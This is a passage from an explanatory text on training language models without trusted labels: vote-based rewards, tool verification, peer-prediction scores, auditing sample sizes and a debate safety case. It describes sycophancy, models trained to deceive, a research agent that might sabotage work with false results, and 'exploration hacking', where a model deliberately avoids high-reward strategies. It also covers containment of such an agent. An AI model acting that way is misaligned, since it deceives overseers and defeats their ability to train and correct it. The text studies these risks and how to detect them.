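Neither rule rejects a wrong answer that has a large majority. Suppose 20 of 32 solutions to the gems problem give the wrong answer, 560, eight give the right answer, 595, and the other four all differ. 560 has 62.5% of the votes and leads by 37.5 percentage points, so it passes both rules. The reward also grows with an answer's share of the votes, so 560 gets a larger reward than it would with a narrow majority. If support for 595 later drops below 12.5%, SCRL may start to penalise it.

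Discussion tends to produce majorities of this kind. When only three copies debate, as in MACA, any two that agree have 67% of the vote, so the first rule would reject only three-way splits. A developer who wants to combine abstention with debate should probably base abstention on the copies' answers from before the discussion, when disagreement is still a sign of difficulty.

### Watching for answers that disappear

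Lin and colleagues use the history of the votes. For each question they track the *flip rate*, which is how often the majority answer has changed over recent training steps. In their runs it fell as right answers disappeared from the votes, before accuracy visibly dropped. Their method, TTRL-Guard, responds in three ways:

- While a question's flip rate is high, it reduces the reward so that early votes count for less.
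- During the same period, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
- Once a contested question has settled, it skips some of the updates on that question.

Compared with ordinary voting, average accuracy over four sets of problems rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The share of problems on which the Llama model got worse during training fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

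The flip rate shows whether a vote has settled, but not whether it settled on the right answer, so TTRL-Guard also holds back learning on questions where the right answer has won. If a wrong answer leads from the start, the majority never flips, and TTRL-Guard reduces the reward slightly, as it does for questions the model always gets right. Lin and colleagues found the most room to intervene on questions that the model initially answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time.

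The flip rate also requires repeated votes on the same question. It couldn't have given any warning in the DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues, because that run passed its peak before the model had trained on every problem once.

### Letting a program check the votes

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from outside the model. A second model, the verifier, turns each solution into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes, typically five instead of one.

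If two solutions to the gems problem end in 560 and fail the check, while a third ends in 595 and passes, the right answer wins by five votes to two. However, the verifier writes its program from the solution's own reasoning, so running the program catches arithmetic errors but not a misreading of the question. If the verifier copies the step 2 × 140 − 35 into the code, the program prints 560 and the wrong answer passes.

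Tool verification beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, by 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 20.8% with tool verification and 15.8% with ordinary voting. The model scored 18.3% when the verifier didn't run code, so half of the gain came from the verifier alone.

The check was unreliable. In tests with three models, fewer than 40% of the solutions that passed were correct. It still helped because correct solutions passed more often than wrong ones. The published figures imply that roughly half of the correct solutions passed, compared with about a fifth of the wrong ones. Because the check made so many errors, giving extra votes to solutions that passed worked better than discarding those that failed.

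Liao and colleagues also tried logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. The verifier wrote the solutions as logical constraints for a solver to check. Training with these checks raised accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, whereas training on ordinary votes lowered it to 48.6%. A solver suits these puzzles because a few constraints can describe the whole problem.

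With a very weak verifier, the labels became less stable than those from a simple vote. Many tasks that need debate also have no program to check the final answer, although tools could still verify individual sub-claims, such as a calculation or a test result.

### Paying for informative answers

*Peer prediction* scores an answer by what it reveals about other respondents' answers. Researchers developed it for surveys and crowdsourcing, where the true answer may be unknown. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains why vote shares alone aren't enough to identify the correct answer. Interpreting a 60% vote for an answer also requires knowing what share would have voted for it if a different answer were true. Respondents' predictions of one another's votes can supply some of this information.

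The *Bayesian truth serum* asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. With two possible answers, the score is

score = log(x / y) + x × log(q / x) + (1 − x) × log((1 − q) / (1 − x))

Here x is the share of respondents who gave the same answer as this respondent, q is this respondent's prediction of that share, and y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of it. The first term rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The rest is zero if the respondent's prediction is perfect and negative otherwise.

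Suppose 60% of a model's copies answer 560 and predict that 90% of all copies will give the same answer. The other 40% answer 595 but predict that only 30% will agree with them, because they identify 560 as a mistake that many copies will make.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | First term | Prediction terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 60% | 81% | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.62 |
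| 595 | 40% | 16% | +0.95 | −0.02 | +0.92 |

The minority answer wins because it is more common than the group predicted. But if every copy had correctly predicted the 60% to 40% split, both answers would have scored zero.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score as the reward in GRPO to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. A 3-billion-parameter model answered each true-or-false training question 64 times after a user had stated an opinion. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. With training on the answer key, 5% of answers changed and accuracy was 97%.

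Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group, an honest answer earns more on average than a sycophantic one. They treat the responses as rational agents that start with the same expectations, each holding a private opinion that carries information about the others' opinions. An honest answer is one that reflects the model's belief, so it can still be incorrect, as it would be if the model wrongly believed the total was 560.

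The method has other weaknesses:

- When all the responses confidently agree, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing, so a wrong consensus stays in place.
- Responses that all state the opposite of what the model believes earn as much as honest ones.
- When the researchers dropped the prediction terms, the model collapsed into giving a single answer to every question.
- Three of the five models tested showed no significant improvement on the true-or-false questions.

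The results also fit the theory poorly. Rewarding only the predictions achieved nearly three-quarters of the reduction in sycophancy that the full score did. A related scoring rule with stronger guarantees for small groups didn't produce a significant reduction. Each version had only one training run, so chance may explain some of these differences.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, do not ask the respondents for predictions. Instead, a separate "expert" model estimates how probable one participant's answer is, before and after it reads another's:

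score of answer A = log P(answer B | answer A) − log P(answer B)

A's score is log 2, about 0.69, if reading A raises the expert's probability for B from 0.2 to 0.4, and −log 2 if it lowers that probability to 0.1. The idea is that an honest, well-informed answer is more useful for predicting what others will say.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers. They then applied DPO to pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better than the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The same DPO training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so it seems to restore knowledge that the deceptive training had hidden rather than correct real mistakes.

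The guarantee requires the participants and experts to share the same expectations, or to form a large pool with varied ones. In a test with four participants, one expert scored deceptive answers higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive, although a smaller expert did better. Shared mistakes could cause the same problem, because one solution that subtracts the 35 twice helps predict another that does the same.

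The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, scores had a correlation with correctness of 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the best one, so even this method needs some trusted labels in practice.

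### Auditing with trusted labels

A trusted label is a verdict the developer has good reason to believe, because it comes from an answer key or careful expert work. A few dozen trusted labels are enough to reveal a collapse. In one run by Mytsyk and colleagues, the automatic selection rule chose a model that appeared free of sycophancy only because it gave the same answers whatever the user said. The researchers used the known answers to 100 validation questions to choose an earlier version instead.

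Developers can also run such checks before training. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some small models confidently agree on false claims. It proposes testing pairs of models on known false claims before using the models in a group. For judged debate, a developer could use labelled cases to measure J and check whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.

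Gradual changes are much harder to detect. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, has risen by five percentage points. The developer takes one sample before training and another during it, allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Each sample then needs about

n = 6.18 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

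wrong answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The factor 6.18 follows from the chosen risk and detection chance. For a rise from 20% to 25%, n = 6.18 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 860. Right answers don't help to measure this rate, so the developer has to label many more responses than that:

| Rise in false positive rate | Wrong answers per sample | Responses to label if 30% are wrong | Responses to label if 10% are wrong |
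|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 340 | 1,100 | 3,400 |
| 20% to 25% | 860 | 2,900 | 8,600 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,210 | 4,000 | 12,000 |

The audit requires checking more answers as the policy improves, because wrong answers become rarer. If the first sample were large enough to estimate the starting rate of 20% almost exactly, each later sample would need only about 420 wrong answers. Frequent checks would require larger samples. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time, and keeping the overall risk near 5% would take about 1,850 wrong answers per sample.

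Each check needs new responses from the current policy and new critiques, because the judge's mistakes depend on the arguments it reads. Using questions with known final answers makes this practical, since a program can mark every new response. The developer must keep these questions out of training. Several responses to one question also provide less information than the same number spread across different questions.

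Even a large audit can miss a fault that affects few questions. In the experiment by Yue and Vance, only twelve of the 750 training questions concerned former capitals. A random sample of 100 questions would have included one or two of them, too few to show that the judge was rejecting nearly all the correct answers on that subject. Grouping the audit by topic helps only if the developer already suspects which topic is affected.

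### What a developer would have to show

Trusted labels are easiest to obtain where debate is least necessary. For other tasks, a developer would have to argue from the design of the training as well as from measurements. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline such an argument. A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing a system safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

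1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. When they play that well, their answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment.
4. The errors that remain can't cause unacceptable harm.

A reward that has stopped rising isn't enough to support the first claim, because a model might deliberately avoid high-reward strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*. One test would be to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing as well as she could. Buhl and colleagues know of no method that reliably rules out exploration hacking.

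The second claim requires a protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat, and human judgments without large systematic errors. To measure such errors, a developer could run trial debates in mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers. The measured error rate might not apply to open research questions, where the developer could only check for known biases. It is also unclear how low the error rate would have to be.

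For the third claim, the company would keep running debates on the agent's answers and actions, and keep training it, throughout deployment. A version of the model trained as a checker would debate each finished research paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. If a flawed paper had an independent 30% chance of passing each debate, it would pass all five of five debates only about 0.2% of the time. But if it passed the first debate because of a blind spot that all the debaters share, repeating the debate would add little protection.

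The fourth claim depends on limiting what the agent can do. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and then the company resets the system. The developer treats every remaining error as if a hostile system had chosen it. This argument doesn't extend to settings where a single mistake could be disastrous.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind, and they expect getting good human judgments to be one of the hardest parts. Letting Bob overrule some of those judgments might help. Suppose people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but nobody knows which. Bob commits to a rule that selects up to this share of questions and may replace the human answers to them. With ideal debaters, Alice then wins only if she has an argument that would hold for any set of errors within the limit.

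The value of ε depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer most debates toward those questions. Conversely, if the debate is about a narrow subject, Bob may be able to overrule every relevant judgment, so Alice loses even when she is right.

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure ε on questions without known answers. For some questions, developers could check the ordinary judgments against better answers from larger teams of experts with more time, although this would miss any mistakes the experts share. They could also raise ε until debate stops making progress on the tasks they care about, then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the method can allow for while remaining useful, but not how often the human judges are wrong.
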